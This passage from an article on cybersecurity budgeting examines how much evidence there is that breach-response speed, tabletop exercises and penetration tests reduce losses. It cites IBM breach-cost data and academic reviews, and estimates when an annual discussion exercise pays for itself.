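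IBM assessed each factor in isolation, so the savings overlap. The savings from the 21 factors that lowered costs in 2025 add up to about $3.8 million, or 85% of the $4.4 million average cost of a breach, but an organisation that adopts all 21 should not expect to save that much. A planner who budgets the $184,000 as the return on a test is probably counting some of the benefit of other controls.

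The evidence on response speed has a similar problem. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average cost of $4.32 million for breaches that organisations identified and contained within 200 days, and $5.65 million for slower ones. Responding faster probably saves money, but large and complicated breaches also take longer to contain and cost more for other reasons. The 200-day cut-off also shows little about the value of containing an intruder in eight minutes instead of an hour. Baker Donelson recommends regular discussion exercises, which it also runs for clients.

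Academic research also offers little evidence on whether rehearsal reduces losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviewed 18 studies of security controls and found that few were designed to test cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial. Vykopal, Čeleda and Švábenský (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Most of the exercises in those 14 did not systematically collect data on what participants learned, let alone on later losses. The figures linking rehearsal to fewer or less costly incidents are therefore all correlations, and they mostly predate AI-driven attacks.

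A discussion exercise is cheap enough to be worth holding anyway. At $100 an hour, 46 hours of staff time cost $4,600. For an organisation with a 10% chance each year of a $1 million incident, cutting that chance by 13% would save an average of $13,000 a year. An annual exercise would therefore pay for itself if about 35% of the association Marsh found were causal, even if it did not reduce the cost of incidents. A $40,000 test by hired attackers would not pay for itself on the same calculation. Its value depends on what it finds, and the case for it is strongest for organisations with more to lose or with important untested systems.
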